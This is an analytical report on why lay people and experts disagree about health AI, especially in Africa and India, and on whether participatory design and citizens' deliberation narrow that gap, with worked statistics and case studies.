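There is some evidence that people with fewer alternatives welcome AI more. In Tully and colleagues' country data, with AI talent held equal, receptivity was about 8 points higher for every 0.1 lower score on the Human Development Index. The index measures income, schooling and life expectancy on a scale from 0 to 1. Brauner and colleagues cite a survey of over 10,000 people in eight countries, including Nigeria and India, that found more enthusiasm in the developing countries. Before respondents in *Nteasee*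 judged the chatbot's reply, the researchers asked them to imagine that they could not easily get a medical check-up, which invited a comparison with having no care.

American opinion fits less well with the idea that having few alternatives makes people hopeful about AI. Yam and colleagues found that people with low incomes, who often have the most trouble getting care, were much less likely than the rich to expect AI to improve patients' health. Poorer people may expect the benefits to go to others, in which case having few alternatives is not enough to make someone hopeful.

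If lay people and experts are making different comparisons, users need a say in which problem the project addresses. Villagers might prefer being able to phone a nurse, or transport to the clinic, over any chatbot. Fischhoff suggests that technical people in the nuclear industry may have favoured a narrow choice between power sources because it kept the discussion within their expertise. AI developers could narrow the discussion in the same way by asking patients only which features a chatbot should have.

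### Responsibility, past failures and colonial history

A patient who tries a tool risks their own health and benefits if it works, whereas a clinician who recommends it may have to answer for harm to someone else. Fear for their reputations was one reason nurse-midwives in Rajasthan ignored the chatbot's questions. This suggests a motive for caution but does not show how strong it is. Researchers could measure its strength by telling clinicians, at random, that either they or the developer would be liable for a tool's errors, and comparing how willing each group was to use it.

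Clinicians also have more chances to see a tool fail. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, a doctor who uses it for 1,000 patients a year would encounter about 20 errors, whereas a patient who uses it twice has only a 4% chance of encountering one (1 − 0.98²) and may not recognise it. But experience does not always improve judgement. Inouzhe Valdes cites experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than a human. A doctor who has seen 20 errors may likewise give too little weight to the 980 correct answers.

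Colonial history gives people in Africa a reason to suspect medical technology from abroad. A 2023 review by Asiedu and colleagues cites scholars who regard colonial history as a social cause of ill health. But the African public shares this history, so it can explain the gap between public and expert views only if experts know more about it or consider it more relevant. The experts in *Nteasee* did connect AI with colonialism more often than the public did, but they were also questioned for longer. If the memory of exploitation does cause the experts' caution, enforceable terms on who owns the data and who profits from them might remove it, but a friendly workshop will not.

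### Differences that come from the method

The way researchers collect opinions can produce a gap by itself. Suppose that 60 out of 100 experts and 60 out of 100 members of the public worry that AI is biased. The experts are interviewed at length, and five-sixths of those who have the worry mention it, which makes 50. The public get a comment box at the end of a survey, and only one-sixth of those who have the worry mention it, which makes 10. The researchers would find a 40-point gap even though the worry is equally common in both groups.

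Lay people and experts can give much closer answers when researchers use the same method for both groups. Brauner and colleagues describe a study by Jensen and colleagues, who interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups said that AI reflects its creators' biases, worried that it would worsen inequality and wanted human oversight in health care. Differences in method could explain much of the gap in *Nteasee*, but not the German gap over AI diagnosis, where both groups answered the same questions.

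Measures of knowledge have a similar weakness. Asiedu and colleagues asked respondents how familiar they were with AI, but *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch between people's ratings of their own AI literacy and their results on objective tests. Researchers would need to test both groups before attributing their disagreement to differences in knowledge.

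| Possible cause of the gap | How researchers could test it | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| One group lacks facts about the tool or about patients' lives | Teach a random half of each group and observe whether their reliance follows the tool's accuracy more closely | **Information**, with developers disclosing failures and patients explaining what care they can get |
| The groups compare the tool with different alternatives | Ask both to rate it against a clinician, self-care and no care | **A say in choosing the problem**, including the right to prefer a solution without AI |
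| The groups weigh harms differently | Give both the same error rates and see whether they still disagree | **Negotiation over values**, such as the lowest accuracy to accept for any language group |
| One group expects to bear the blame or the harm | Vary at random who is liable for errors or who owns the data | **Protection from harm**, through clear liability, error reporting and the power to stop the tool |
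| The researchers questioned the groups differently | Put the same questions about the same tool to both, in the same format | **Better measurement**, before anyone tries to change either group's opinion |

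## How participatory projects involve patients and health workers

Patients and health workers can help choose the problem a health AI project addresses, collect data, design the tool, evaluate it and govern its use. Early decisions limit later ones, so people who join earlier can change more.

### Choosing the problem

Choosing a problem includes deciding what a model should predict. In *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) explain that the American algorithm missed many Black patients who needed extra care because its designers used past spending as a measure of need at this stage. Martin and colleagues think Black community members would probably have prevented the mistake if they had taken part as equals, which is plausible but untested.

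They propose a method known as community-based system dynamics, in which the people affected by a problem draw its causes before anyone builds a model. Participants start with a causal loop diagram, which links causes to effects with arrows. A plus sign means that the effect moves in the same direction as the cause, and a minus sign means that it moves in the opposite direction. Patients could have drawn the algorithm's effects like this:

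access to care →(+) past spending →(+) predicted need →(+) places in the extra-care programme →(+) access to care

The last arrow leads back to the start, so the loop reinforces itself. Patients with poor access spend little, get low scores and miss the programme that would have improved their access. Other loops are balancing. For example, a popular clinic attracts more patients, but longer queues then put some of them off.

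A stock-and-flow diagram adds quantities. A stock is something that accumulates, such as a waiting list, and flows fill or drain it. Suppose a clinic can see 20 pregnant women a day and 18 come. If a new chatbot persuades six more to come each day, 24 arrive and 20 are seen, so the waiting list grows by four a day. After a five-day week, 20 women are waiting, which is a full day's work. The chatbot could therefore delay care even if its advice is correct. If participants simulated this before the chatbot launched, they could ask for an extra clinic session to be added first, or choose a different project.

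The method also aims to teach communities to build such models themselves, so that they do more than supply information. A follow-up paper, *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020), adds that participants should learn to negotiate what fairness means in their setting. The diagram records the group's assumptions, which outsiders can challenge. It can still be wrong, and learning to make one takes time that many patients cannot give for free. Martin and colleagues cite uses in maternal and child health and other fields, but do not report a machine learning product built this way.

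An African project called HASH held three workshops on AI for maternal, sexual and reproductive health. According to *Exploring Perceptions of Leveraging AI to Improve Outcomes*, the organisers invited people from eight groups, including health care providers, AI developers, venture capitalists, religious leaders and people aged 15 to 24. They looked for representatives who could express their views clearly, which favours confident speakers. Pregnant women were not one of the eight groups, although some may have attended as members of another. With AI as their subject, the workshops also started from the premise that it would be part of the answer.

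### Collecting data

AfriMed-QA (Olatunji, Nimo et al., 2024) is a collection of 15,275 medical questions for testing language models. The questions came from 621 contributors in 16 African countries, through a website run by Intron Health. Doctors and medical trainees supplied about 5,300 exam-style questions. The organisers told them to use African sources and avoid American exam material. Clinicians and lay people wrote another 10,000 questions of the kind a patient might ask. The organisers gave them short scenarios, such as a roommate with stomach pain, based on 472 conditions and complaints common in Africa, and asked them to draw on experience in their communities.

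Contributors earned between $5 and $100 an hour, depending on their expertise and the difficulty of the task. Each could submit at most 300 questions, which prevented a few enthusiasts from dominating the collection. Contributors decided what to ask, while the organisers chose the formats, conditions and quality standards. Anyone may use the resulting public dataset for non-commercial purposes.

The best of the 30 models tested, GPT-4o, answered 79% of the experts' multiple-choice questions correctly, about nine points less than on American exam questions. The difficulty of the questions may explain part of the difference, because models did relatively well on those that mentioned African places. Small models mostly scored between 40% and 60%, which matters for clinics with poor internet because these models are the easiest to run on local equipment. Newer models have replaced all of those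 tested, but developers can use the same questions to test the new ones.

The experts interviewed by Asiedu and colleagues listed good and bad ways to collect data, and projects like this one can use their list as a checklist. The last column of the table adds evidence an outsider could ask for.

| Subject | Good practice | Bad practice | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local researchers | Work with researchers and organisations in the country | Involve them as tokens instead of true collaborators | Who chose the question and controls the budget |
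| Consent | Explain the purpose and obtain informed consent | Coerce people or withhold information | Consent forms in local languages |
| Payment | Compensate people appropriately | Underpay or exploit people who label data | Hourly pay, including training time |
| Community health workers | Engage with communities directly | Rely too heavily on these workers | Hours requested from each worker |
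| Coverage | Include varied regions within and between countries | Take biased data from hospitals or the internet | Numbers by region and language |
| Benefit | Make sure the people who supply data benefit | Make models unavailable where the data came from | Where people can use the tool, and its price |

AfriMed-QA does well on payment and on involving African researchers. Its coverage is weaker, since all the questions are in English and more than 60% of the experts' multiple-choice questions came from West Africa. Whether contributors' communities benefit depends on what developers do with the results. Mercy Asiedu, who led *Nteasee*, was also a senior author of AfriMed-QA, so the project and the checklist are not fully independent.

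### Designing the tool

*Designing Around Stigma* (Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot about menstrual health that researchers designed with women at a public college in a low-income part of Lahore, Pakistan. Thirty women aged 18 to 22 each attended one of six workshops, in groups of five classmates. Two female researchers led the sessions in Urdu and began with jokes and stories about menstrual myths. Participants then tried ChatGPT on a researcher's phone and discussed its replies.

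Several features of the chatbot came from these sessions:

- **Platform:** The college had no Wi-Fi, and students bought cheap data packages that covered WhatsApp but not general web browsing, so the researchers put the chatbot on WhatsApp.
- **Language:** The women wrote Urdu in Latin letters, mixed with English. The researchers added software to help the chatbot reply in the right language.
- **Length:** Participants skimmed ChatGPT's long replies, so the researchers set a limit of 120 words.
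- **Content:** ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers about whether "filthy blood" stays in the body. The researchers collected 47 questions and myths from the workshops, and a gynaecologist wrote or checked answers for the chatbot to draw on.

Seven of the women tested the chatbot for a week and complained of slow replies. The researchers tried to fix this before 13 women used it for two weeks. The paper clearly records which remark led to which feature. But the researchers chose the features and the gynaecologist controlled the medical content, so on Arnstein's ladder this was closer to consultation than partnership. Workshop participants received refreshments worth about 30 US cents and no money. Holding sessions at the college saved them a journey but limited the project to women who were there.

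That choice of participants influenced the design. The college women preferred typing to speaking, partly because the subject was so private. In *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), 20 community health workers in rural India tested a chatbot for practising difficult conversations. One worker preferred speech because she found small text on a phone hard to read. A text-only chatbot could suit students in Lahore but exclude many of their mothers. However, relatives can overhear speech. At least six of the 13 women in the Lahore trial shared a phone with a mother or sister.

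Politeness can also mislead designers. Fourteen of the 16 Indian health workers who completed a conversation with the practice chatbot praised its realism or ease of use, but researchers were watching, and the paper cautions that novelty and a wish to please may have influenced the answers. Deference is a greater risk when patients sit beside doctors or officials. *Transforming maternal health in Ethiopia*, a design project that did not involve AI, therefore began with separate sessions for pregnant women and their husbands. Health workers, religious leaders and local officials joined in a later round, after the facilitators had spent three weeks drawing out the main points. This helps patients speak freely but gives facilitators great influence over what the officials hear, so patients should be able to check the summary.

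In *Supporting Contraceptive Decision-Making in the Intermediated Pharmacy Setting in Kenya* (2025), Kenyan researchers held three workshops with 33 girls and young women and a separate one with ten pharmacy staff to improve an app about contraception. They revised the app between sessions, so later groups could react to changes that earlier ones had prompted. A practice session can catch more basic problems. In *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025), a pilot in London led researchers to replace the word "chatbot" with the Spanish for "virtual assistant" and to bring spare tablets to workshops in Argentina and Peru for participants without a suitable phone.

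Keeping people involved in a project is harder than inviting them. *Co-designing the 'Empower Community Health' programme*, about a training programme in Ethiopia that did not use AI, records attendance at three weekly workshops. Six community health workers came to each of the first two workshops and three came to the last, while the number of patients with chronic diseases fell from three to one. All three health managers attended the last workshop, where the organisers presented the draft plan, so managers' share of attendance rose from 21% to 33%. Readers can use an attendance list like this one to see whose agreement a "consensus" includes. Paying participants for lost work and travel might have kept more patients and health workers involved.

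Patients and professionals can also want conflicting things. *Building models, building capacity* (Sendak, Young and colleagues, 2025) describes HEROIC, a project in Louisiana to identify people who might benefit from PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. In focus groups, members of two community organisations objected to reducing a person's risk to one number. They wanted someone they trusted to explain the reasons and discuss prevention. The 12 clinicians interviewed did not want extra work or more alerts, and suggested that nurses and assistants should be the main users because they spend the most time with patients. These requests are partly compatible, but the conversations the community members wanted take staff time. A baseline model already existed, so neither group was choosing whether to use one.

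Participation can even make a model less accurate. In another HIV project that Sendak and colleagues describe, clinicians wanted the system to include their usual criteria, so the researchers made it flag patients who met those criteria as well as patients with high scores. This caused more false alarms, but the researchers hoped clinicians would trust the system more and prescribe PrEP to more people who needed it.

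### Evaluating the answers

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes Samiksha, a project in India that asked community members what to test AI models on and how good the answers were. The researchers first interviewed five health organisations about the questions people ask and what makes an answer useful. Fifteen paid workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The questions included whether eating papaya leaves helps against dengue and whether women who often wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Twenty-three workers, including 12 of the question writers, rated three models' replies for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and recorded the reasons for their ratings as voice notes.

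The organisations said that a chatbot should begin by asking for missing details, because people often leave them out, as chatbot users in the British experiment did. This was one of the community's most useful suggestions, but the researchers left it out of the four criteria because Samiksha tested single replies instead of conversations.

Workers were confident in judging clarity and relevance but found accuracy difficult to judge. AfriMed-QA avoided this problem by having lay people rate whether an answer was relevant, helpful and suited to local conditions, while only clinicians rated correctness. Its lay raters preferred language models' answers to clinicians' shorter ones, but this is weak evidence of which were medically safer. A sensible division would require each answer to pass both tests, with community members having the final say on whether they can understand and follow the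 advice, and clinicians on whether it is correct.

Using AI to rate the answers would save money, but its ratings differed from people's. Two language models gave the same answers nearly perfect scores, and their ratings had a correlation of only about 0.13 with people's, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two models' ratings were more closely correlated with each other (0.40). Some of the disagreement may come from inconsistent human ratings, but the people noticed missing information and language errors that the models overlooked.

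The workers earned 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each evaluation. The health organisations received nothing, though Hamna and colleagues plan to pay organisations in future. All 15 question writers used chatbots regularly, and 14 had at least an undergraduate education. They knew the languages and customs, but could not represent people who cannot read or have never used a chatbot.

Clinicians can also help decide what counts as a positive result. South African clinicians and radiographers worked with Dutch engineers on CAD4Kids, a programme that reads children's chest images. They chose the diagnostic targets and adjusted the detection thresholds for local diseases, according to *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*. With a lower threshold, the programme finds more sick children but also flags more healthy ones for further tests. Parents who have to pay for travel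 to those tests therefore have a stake in the choice of threshold too.

### Governing a tool in use

A chatbot's risks continue after the design work ends. Aimee, an AI companion on WhatsApp, advises young South Africans about HIV and sexual health. Its developer, Audere, told Managed Healthcare Executive that it had spent 18 months designing the service with young women and men. *Self-Care from Anywhere* (Bokolo, Govathson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Aimee with 97 young women and 44 health workers. The women gave it 87.7 out of 100 for ease of use, although all could read English and most had finished high school. Health workers can read summaries of the conversations on a separate website and follow up with users. Most liked it, but 23% worried about their workflow and managing more clients.

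Those worries matter most outside working hours, when no nurse is available. In *Community Voices at the Centre*, Tata (2026) reports that 9,310 young people joined the service during a nine-month study and that nearly 30% of messages arrived during those hours. Users were also more likely to seek help with a crisis or emotional distress then. One user told the chatbot in their third conversation that she was thinking of ending her life. Software can detect such a message and alert staff, but someone still has to decide who will answer and who will pay them.

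Despite its title, Tata's presentation describes monitoring for harm but no group of users who can change the alert rules or suspend the chatbot. Such decisions affect many people. In late 2025, allAfrica reported that about 8,600 users would move from Aimee to Self-Cav, a successor endorsed by the health department.

Professional oversight is often limited as well. One developer interviewed for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* described a team that checks its AI's suggestions every day and reworks them where necessary. Users could see whether these checks work if the team published the number of errors and what it did about them. HIV medicine has a precedent for giving patients more authority. Sendak and colleagues recount how Americans with HIV organised, learned the science of clinical trials and won seats at the National Institutes of Health and drug companies,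 where they influenced how trials were designed and which drugs were studied.

### Illustration: a pregnancy-advice chatbot

In an imaginary project, a developer proposes a chatbot for pregnant women in a rural district where most people speak one language and a fifth speak another. The project pays participants a day's wages and their bus fare, and holds the first meetings in villages. Pregnant women meet separately from clinicians and officials, in their own language, with the materials read aloud. The women then choose representatives to negotiate with the clinicians and officials.

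| Decision | Pregnant women | Community health workers | Clinicians | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Know when a trip to the clinic is worth the fare | Get fewer night calls about minor complaints | Avoid advice on medicines | Answer any question about pregnancy |
| Languages | Speech in both languages | Short text to show to families | Unmistakable words for danger signs | The main language first |
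| Accuracy | Equally good advice for every village | Few false alarms | Few missed emergencies | 90% of answers correct overall |
| Human help | Somebody they know, at any hour | Payment for night duty | Calls only for urgent cases | An automatic message to the clinic |

The women first consider a telephone line and a transport fund as alternatives. They prefer the fund, but the district can afford only a small one, so the group agrees to combine it with a chatbot. The chatbot will help women decide whether to travel now, wait for the next clinic day or stay at home, but it will not recommend medicines. The minutes record the rejected options and the reasons.

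The developers agree to launch in both languages, with speech and text. Local speakers translate the advice, and other speakers translate it back without seeing the original. The back-translation shows that a polite phrase for bleeding could also mean a normal period, so women choose a clearer phrase and a midwife confirms its medical meaning.

**Accuracy.** The developers' target could hide a serious problem. If the chatbot is right 93% of the time in the main language and 78% in the other, its overall accuracy is:

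(0.80 × 93%) + (0.20 × 78%) = 90%

The group therefore sets two conditions for release. The gap in accuracy between languages must be less than five percentage points, even after allowing for chance. Accuracy must also be at least 90% in each language, because a chatbot that was right half the time in both would have no gap but would still be dangerous.

The second condition determines how much testing the project needs. With 100 questions in each language and 92% accuracy in both, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 7.5 points, so the true gap could exceed five points even if the test found none. With 400 questions in each, the margin falls to about 3.8 points, so a measured gap of one point would pass and a gap of two would not. Clinicians judge correctness, while women and community health workers check whether people understand the advice. They test danger signs separately, since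 a good average could hide missed emergencies. If the second language fails, the developers need the consent of representatives of its speakers to release the main-language version alone.

PATH's *AI and Public Health* (2026), a report on discussions among health and technology specialists, warns that tools which flagged every case as high-risk overwhelmed community health workers. It recommends that these workers sort cases by urgency and leave medical decisions to medical officers. The group follows this advice and estimates the workload before launch. If 500 women each send four messages a week and 3% are urgent, staff will receive 60 urgent messages a week. If 30% of those arrive outside clinic hours, as in South Africa, that is 18 a week. An overcautious chatbot that flagged 30% of all messages would raise both numbers tenfold.

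The district agrees to pay a community health worker and a nurse to be on call. For the clearest danger signs, the chatbot tells the woman to leave for the hospital immediately, without waiting for a reply. A panel made up mostly of mothers and community health workers reviews missed calls and complaints every month and can suspend the service. If the district stops paying for night cover, the chatbot stops giving individual advice at night and plays a recording of the danger signs and the hospital's emergency number.

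## Whether participation narrows the gap

Asiedu and colleagues recommend a participatory approach to narrow the gap between public optimism and expert caution. No published study seems to have tested this on both groups at once. Researchers have measured lay people's views of health AI before and after they learned about and discussed it, and support usually rose. Greater public support would narrow the gap where experts are more hopeful than the public, but widen it where the public is already more hopeful.

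### What counts as narrowing

"Narrowing the gap" could mean four things, of which closer average ratings are the easiest to measure and the least valuable. Suppose patients rate a tool 4 out of 5, doctors rate it 3, and an independent test shows it deserves a 2. If a workshop brings both groups to 3.5, the gap disappears, but the doctors' rating becomes less accurate.

Patients and doctors could also come to understand each other's reasons without changing their ratings. A doctor might learn that a patient's only alternative to a chatbot is a neighbour's guess, and the patient might learn why the doctor worries that a chatbot will falsely reassure people.

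Better-calibrated trust can mean lower trust overall. In the GPT-3 experiment, lay people rated as valid 95% of the accurate AI answers and 87% of the inaccurate ones. Given equal numbers of each, they would accept 91% of the answers and judge only 54% correctly. If a workshop taught them to spot gaps in an answer, and they then accepted 91% of the accurate answers and 45% of the inaccurate ones, they would accept 68% overall and judge 73% correctly. A survey would show a 23-point fall in trust, even though their judgement had improved by 19 points.

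The fourth possibility is a product that addresses both sides' concerns without requiring anyone to change their opinion of AI in general, like the hypothetical pregnancy chatbot with its two languages and on-call nurse.

Calibrated trust and a better product matter whether or not they narrow the gap, because they affect whether patients get the right care. The public and experts can help achieve both by understanding each other's reasons. Closer ratings are welcome only if they result from one of these improvements.

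A jury on prostate cancer screening, which did not involve AI, shows how lower trust can be a successful outcome. *Involving a Citizens' Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer* reports that 71% of the 15 jurors thought the PSA blood test useful beforehand, and 60% would have recommended it to a relative. Among the 13 who answered again after hearing the evidence, those figures fell to 31% and 15%. One juror wondered why doctors used the test so widely, given its known limits. If success were measured by support for the test, the jury would count as a failure.

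### Lay opinion before and after deliberation

In a citizens' jury, a few dozen people chosen to resemble the population hear evidence, question experts and write recommendations. Australia held a national jury on AI in diagnosis in March and April 2023, which Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024) describe in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* The organisers invited 6,000 randomly chosen households, received 109 eligible replies and selected 30 people. The jurors spent 15 days learning and talking online, then three days together in Sydney, and 28 of the 30 finished.

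*Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of jurors who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%, or from about three people to 24. Support for AI also rose, but the jurors attached conditions, including an independently governed national charter for health AI and mandatory reporting of bad outcomes. Like many experts, they worried about biased algorithms and about clinicians relying too much on automated advice.

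These results do not show whether the jurors' trust became better calibrated. People can feel knowledgeable and still misjudge a chatbot's answer, and the organisers did not report testing how well the jurors judged such answers. There was also no comparison group. The few people who accepted the invitation were probably more interested in the subject than most Australians, and nearly a third of the jurors felt they had too little time.

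For *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms*, Carter, Carolan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 50 women aged 50 to 74 before and after shorter online discussions, which lasted about two hours. These women also became more supportive of AI in breast screening. They attached more importance to accuracy and to being able to talk to a person, and less to saving money. They had watched a video before the discussion and later repeated its claims that AI does not get bored, tired or distracted. A video about radiologists who followed an AI's wrong suggestions might have had a different effect.

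Discussion can bring lay people's views closer together without changing the average much. In *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2025) describe eight discussion groups with 47 Australians. Stronger supporters and opponents both tended to move towards "somewhat support". The moderators had asked whether anyone wanted to change their answer after hearing the others, so some participants may have moved to fit in. Discussion does not always produce agreement. In *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying*, most jurors began in favour of changing the law, some were uncertain and one was opposed. By the end, nine firmly supported a change and five firmly opposed it.

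Even large changes are hard to interpret in small groups. *Societal views on using risk-based innovations to inform cancer screening* reports that support for using personal risk assessments in decisions about cancer care rose from 12 to 17 of 24 jurors. Even if no jurors moved the other way, five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in 16.

Informed lay people may also keep priorities that differ from those of professionals. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report on two 18-member British juries. The jurors chose between a very accurate AI that gave no explanation and less accurate ones that explained more. Among them, 86% preferred the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and 92% for matching kidneys to patients, but only 22% chose it for a criminal justice decision. Van der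 Veer and colleagues conclude that the public may value explanations in health care less than professionals often assume. A project that persuaded the jurors to adopt the professional view would have narrowed a gap by sacrificing what the jurors wanted.

### Forums that included poorer countries

The largest before-and-after studies that included poorer countries were about AI in general. Meta, which develops AI, ran them with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab as online forums where participants read briefing materials, discussed proposals in small groups and questioned experts. The 2024 forum had nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and another 1,033 people answered only the surveys, according to the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025).

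The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) later compared forums in nine countries. In all of them, more people thought AI had a positive impact on their lives after deliberating than before. The table gives six of the ten results.

| Country and year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 2024 | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| India, 2024 | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| South Africa, 2024 | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| Germany, 2023 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
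| United States, 2023 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| United States, 2025 | 38.2% | 47.2% |

If opinions of health AI behaved in the same way, the effect on the gap would depend on whether the public started out more or less favorable than the experts. In Pew's American survey, 84% of AI experts and 44% of the public expected AI to benefit medical care. A 10-point rise among the public would cut that gap from 40 points to 30. But suppose that in Nigeria 76% of the public and 60% of doctors would trust an AI diagnosis. The same rise would widen the gap from 16 points to 26. Deliberation could therefore appear to succeed in the United States and fail in Nigeria while having the same effect on the public in both.

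Participants became more wary of some uses of AI despite greater optimism. Among Americans who discussed AI glasses in 2025, opposition to glasses that automatically decide when to record rose from 55% to 73%. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that participants answered more factual questions about AI correctly afterwards and became less supportive of AI agents acting on their own without transparency. These participants seem to have become more selective, though preferences about privacy or autonomy cannot be checked against a correct answer.

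The evidence on medicine is thinner. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum with 503 people in the United States and India in November 2025. Participants were cautious about AI agents in medicine and finance, but more open to them with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. Such a safeguard could satisfy a hopeful patient and a cautious doctor without either changing their general view of AI.

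None of the studies with before-and-after results on health AI took place in a poor country. The closest to a low-resource setting was in Michigan, where Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues (*Community perspectives on health AI*, 2026) held five online deliberations with 159 people. Nearly half lived in areas that a US index classes as highly vulnerable, and one community partner served residents of a public housing estate in Detroit. The researchers surveyed trust before and after each five-and-a-half-hour session but left those results for a separate publication.

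This kind of research is possible even where people are poor and have little schooling. Chen (2021) studied a deliberative poll held in Tamale, Ghana, in 2015 on farming, the environment and public health, and asked how such events can help people with limited education discuss complex issues. Nigeria has also held one on antibiotic resistance, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling on AMR Country Report Nigeria* (2026). Researchers could use the same method for health AI, in local languages and with spoken materials.

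### Experts who answer questions but do not deliberate

Most of these projects gave experts no chance to change their minds. The Australian jury excluded clinicians and people who develop or implement AI. Four experts recorded talks and answered the jurors' questions, but the organisers measured only the jurors' opinions. Experts also sat on panels in the Meta forums. If the gap closes under these arrangements, it can only be because the public's views changed.

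Separating the groups makes sense because a confident doctor can easily dominate a discussion with patients. For this reason, the 12 people with computing experience in the Australian discussion groups had their own sessions. But experts could also meet separately, hear what patients said, and answer the same survey before and after.

The Michigan project came closest to including both sides, because 47% of its participants worked in health care. That group could include receptionists as well as doctors, so the figure does not show how many participants were experts. Still, the researchers could compare how trust changed among people who worked in health care and people who did not.

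It is also hard to tell from participants' own reports whether they understand each other's reasons. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in the five-country forum felt it had exposed them to alternative perspectives. Those perspectives came largely from other members of the public. In a stricter test, patients would state the doctors' main objection to a tool, doctors would state the patients' main reason for wanting it, and each group would judge whether the other had stated its view correctly.

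### Education without discussion

Deliberation includes a good deal of education, so part of its effect may come from the briefing materials alone. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled deliberative poll on using AI to place refugees, help unemployed people into work and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive overall, but they learned about these uses and discussed them in the same event, so the result does not separate the effect of learning from that of discussion. The Meta forums have the same limitation, because their control groups received neither briefing nor discussion.

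Efendic and colleagues found that reading alone can also change opinions. The studies by Tully and colleagues give no reason to expect that learning about AI always raises support. The effect probably depends on what people learn and what they believed before, which may be why the prostate jury turned against a test while the women in the mammogram study became keener on AI.

People can raise points in discussion that a lesson would leave out. The Australian jurors agreed that AI should treat minorities fairly, and most wanted developers to use varied training data. One juror objected to making varied data compulsory, because a specialised data set might serve a minority better. A standard lesson on bias might have taught varied data as the solution.

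The jury's organisers surveyed jurors at the start, after the online phase and after the meeting in Sydney. Comparing the three surveys could help separate the effects of learning and meeting in person, though jurors had already talked to each other online. A cleaner design would randomly assign people to no briefing, a briefing alone, or a briefing followed by discussion. If the briefing alone calibrated people's trust just as well, organisers would need other reasons to hold a workshop, such as a better product or people's right to a say.

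### Criticisms of participation

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane et al., 2020) warns of "participation-washing", in which companies can obtain useful work from communities without recognising it as work and use the appearance of consultation as public relations. It also argues that good participation depends on local context, which conflicts with the industry's wish to sell the same product everywhere.

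Organisers can answer the charge of unpaid labour by paying participants. Each Australian juror received 1,015 Australian dollars for at least 24 hours' work, or at most about 42 dollars an hour. Payment does not resolve the concern that participation is public relations, because a company can pay participants well and still ignore them. The announcement of the November 2025 forum quotes executives welcoming the public's feedback but includes no commitment to adopt any of it. A company could address this concern by promising in advance to accept each recommendation or explain publicly why not. Sloane and colleagues also propose a database of failed participation projects, so that others can learn from them.

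Participants can still lack power even when they are paid well and the reporting is honest. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane and colleagues (2022) recount how American corporations took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to improve office technology and save time and money. Customers got somewhat better products, but participants did not necessarily benefit and were very unlikely to gain power. Birhane and colleagues also note that people must know they are participating, which rules out counting patients as participants merely because a developer used their records.

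One reply is that a better product is worth having even if nobody gains power. A Thai patient who avoids a needless journey benefits whether or not a nurse had a vote on the referral rule. But power matters when interests conflict. If a company decides that supporting a minority language costs too much, the people it only consulted cannot stop it from dropping the language.

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado and colleagues (2023) examined published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that most projects consulted people without giving them a real share in decisions. If a consultation fails to improve trust or the product, that is weak evidence of what shared decisions would achieve. Researchers should therefore report which decisions participants could make and which of their requests the developers refused.

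Even a community that controls its own chatbot may depend on a model built elsewhere. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (Suresh et al., 2024) discusses large models that companies train for general use and others adapt to particular tasks. These models are not built for a specific context, and their owners are not accountable to any given community. Penda's clinicians, for example, could influence when AI Consult displayed a warning, but not how OpenAI trained GPT-4o.

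Local groups can still decide a great deal about a tool built on such a model, including which medical documents it draws on, which languages it must pass tests in, which questions it refuses and who answers when it cannot. They have the least influence when the supplier replaces the model. Users who have learned when to trust the old version may misjudge the new one, so a contract should let the community test each new version and keep the old one until the new one passes.

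### The size of a fair test

A fair test would give one group of people a briefing about a health chatbot, and another group the same briefing plus a co-design project. Suppose researchers want to know whether co-design makes the public more alert to risk. In the African survey, 47% of the public were at least moderately concerned about health AI. To detect a rise to 57%, the number needed in each arm of the trial is:

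n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.47 × 0.53 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.10² ≈ 388

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

People from the same village, or patients at the same hospital, tend to give similar answers, so the trial needs a larger sample. If 20 people take part in each community and the intra-community correlation is 0.05, the researchers must multiply the sample by 1 + (19 × 0.05) = 1.95. Each arm then needs about 757 people in 38 communities, or roughly 1,500 people in 76 communities in total. Questioning the same people before and after would reduce the required sample somewhat.

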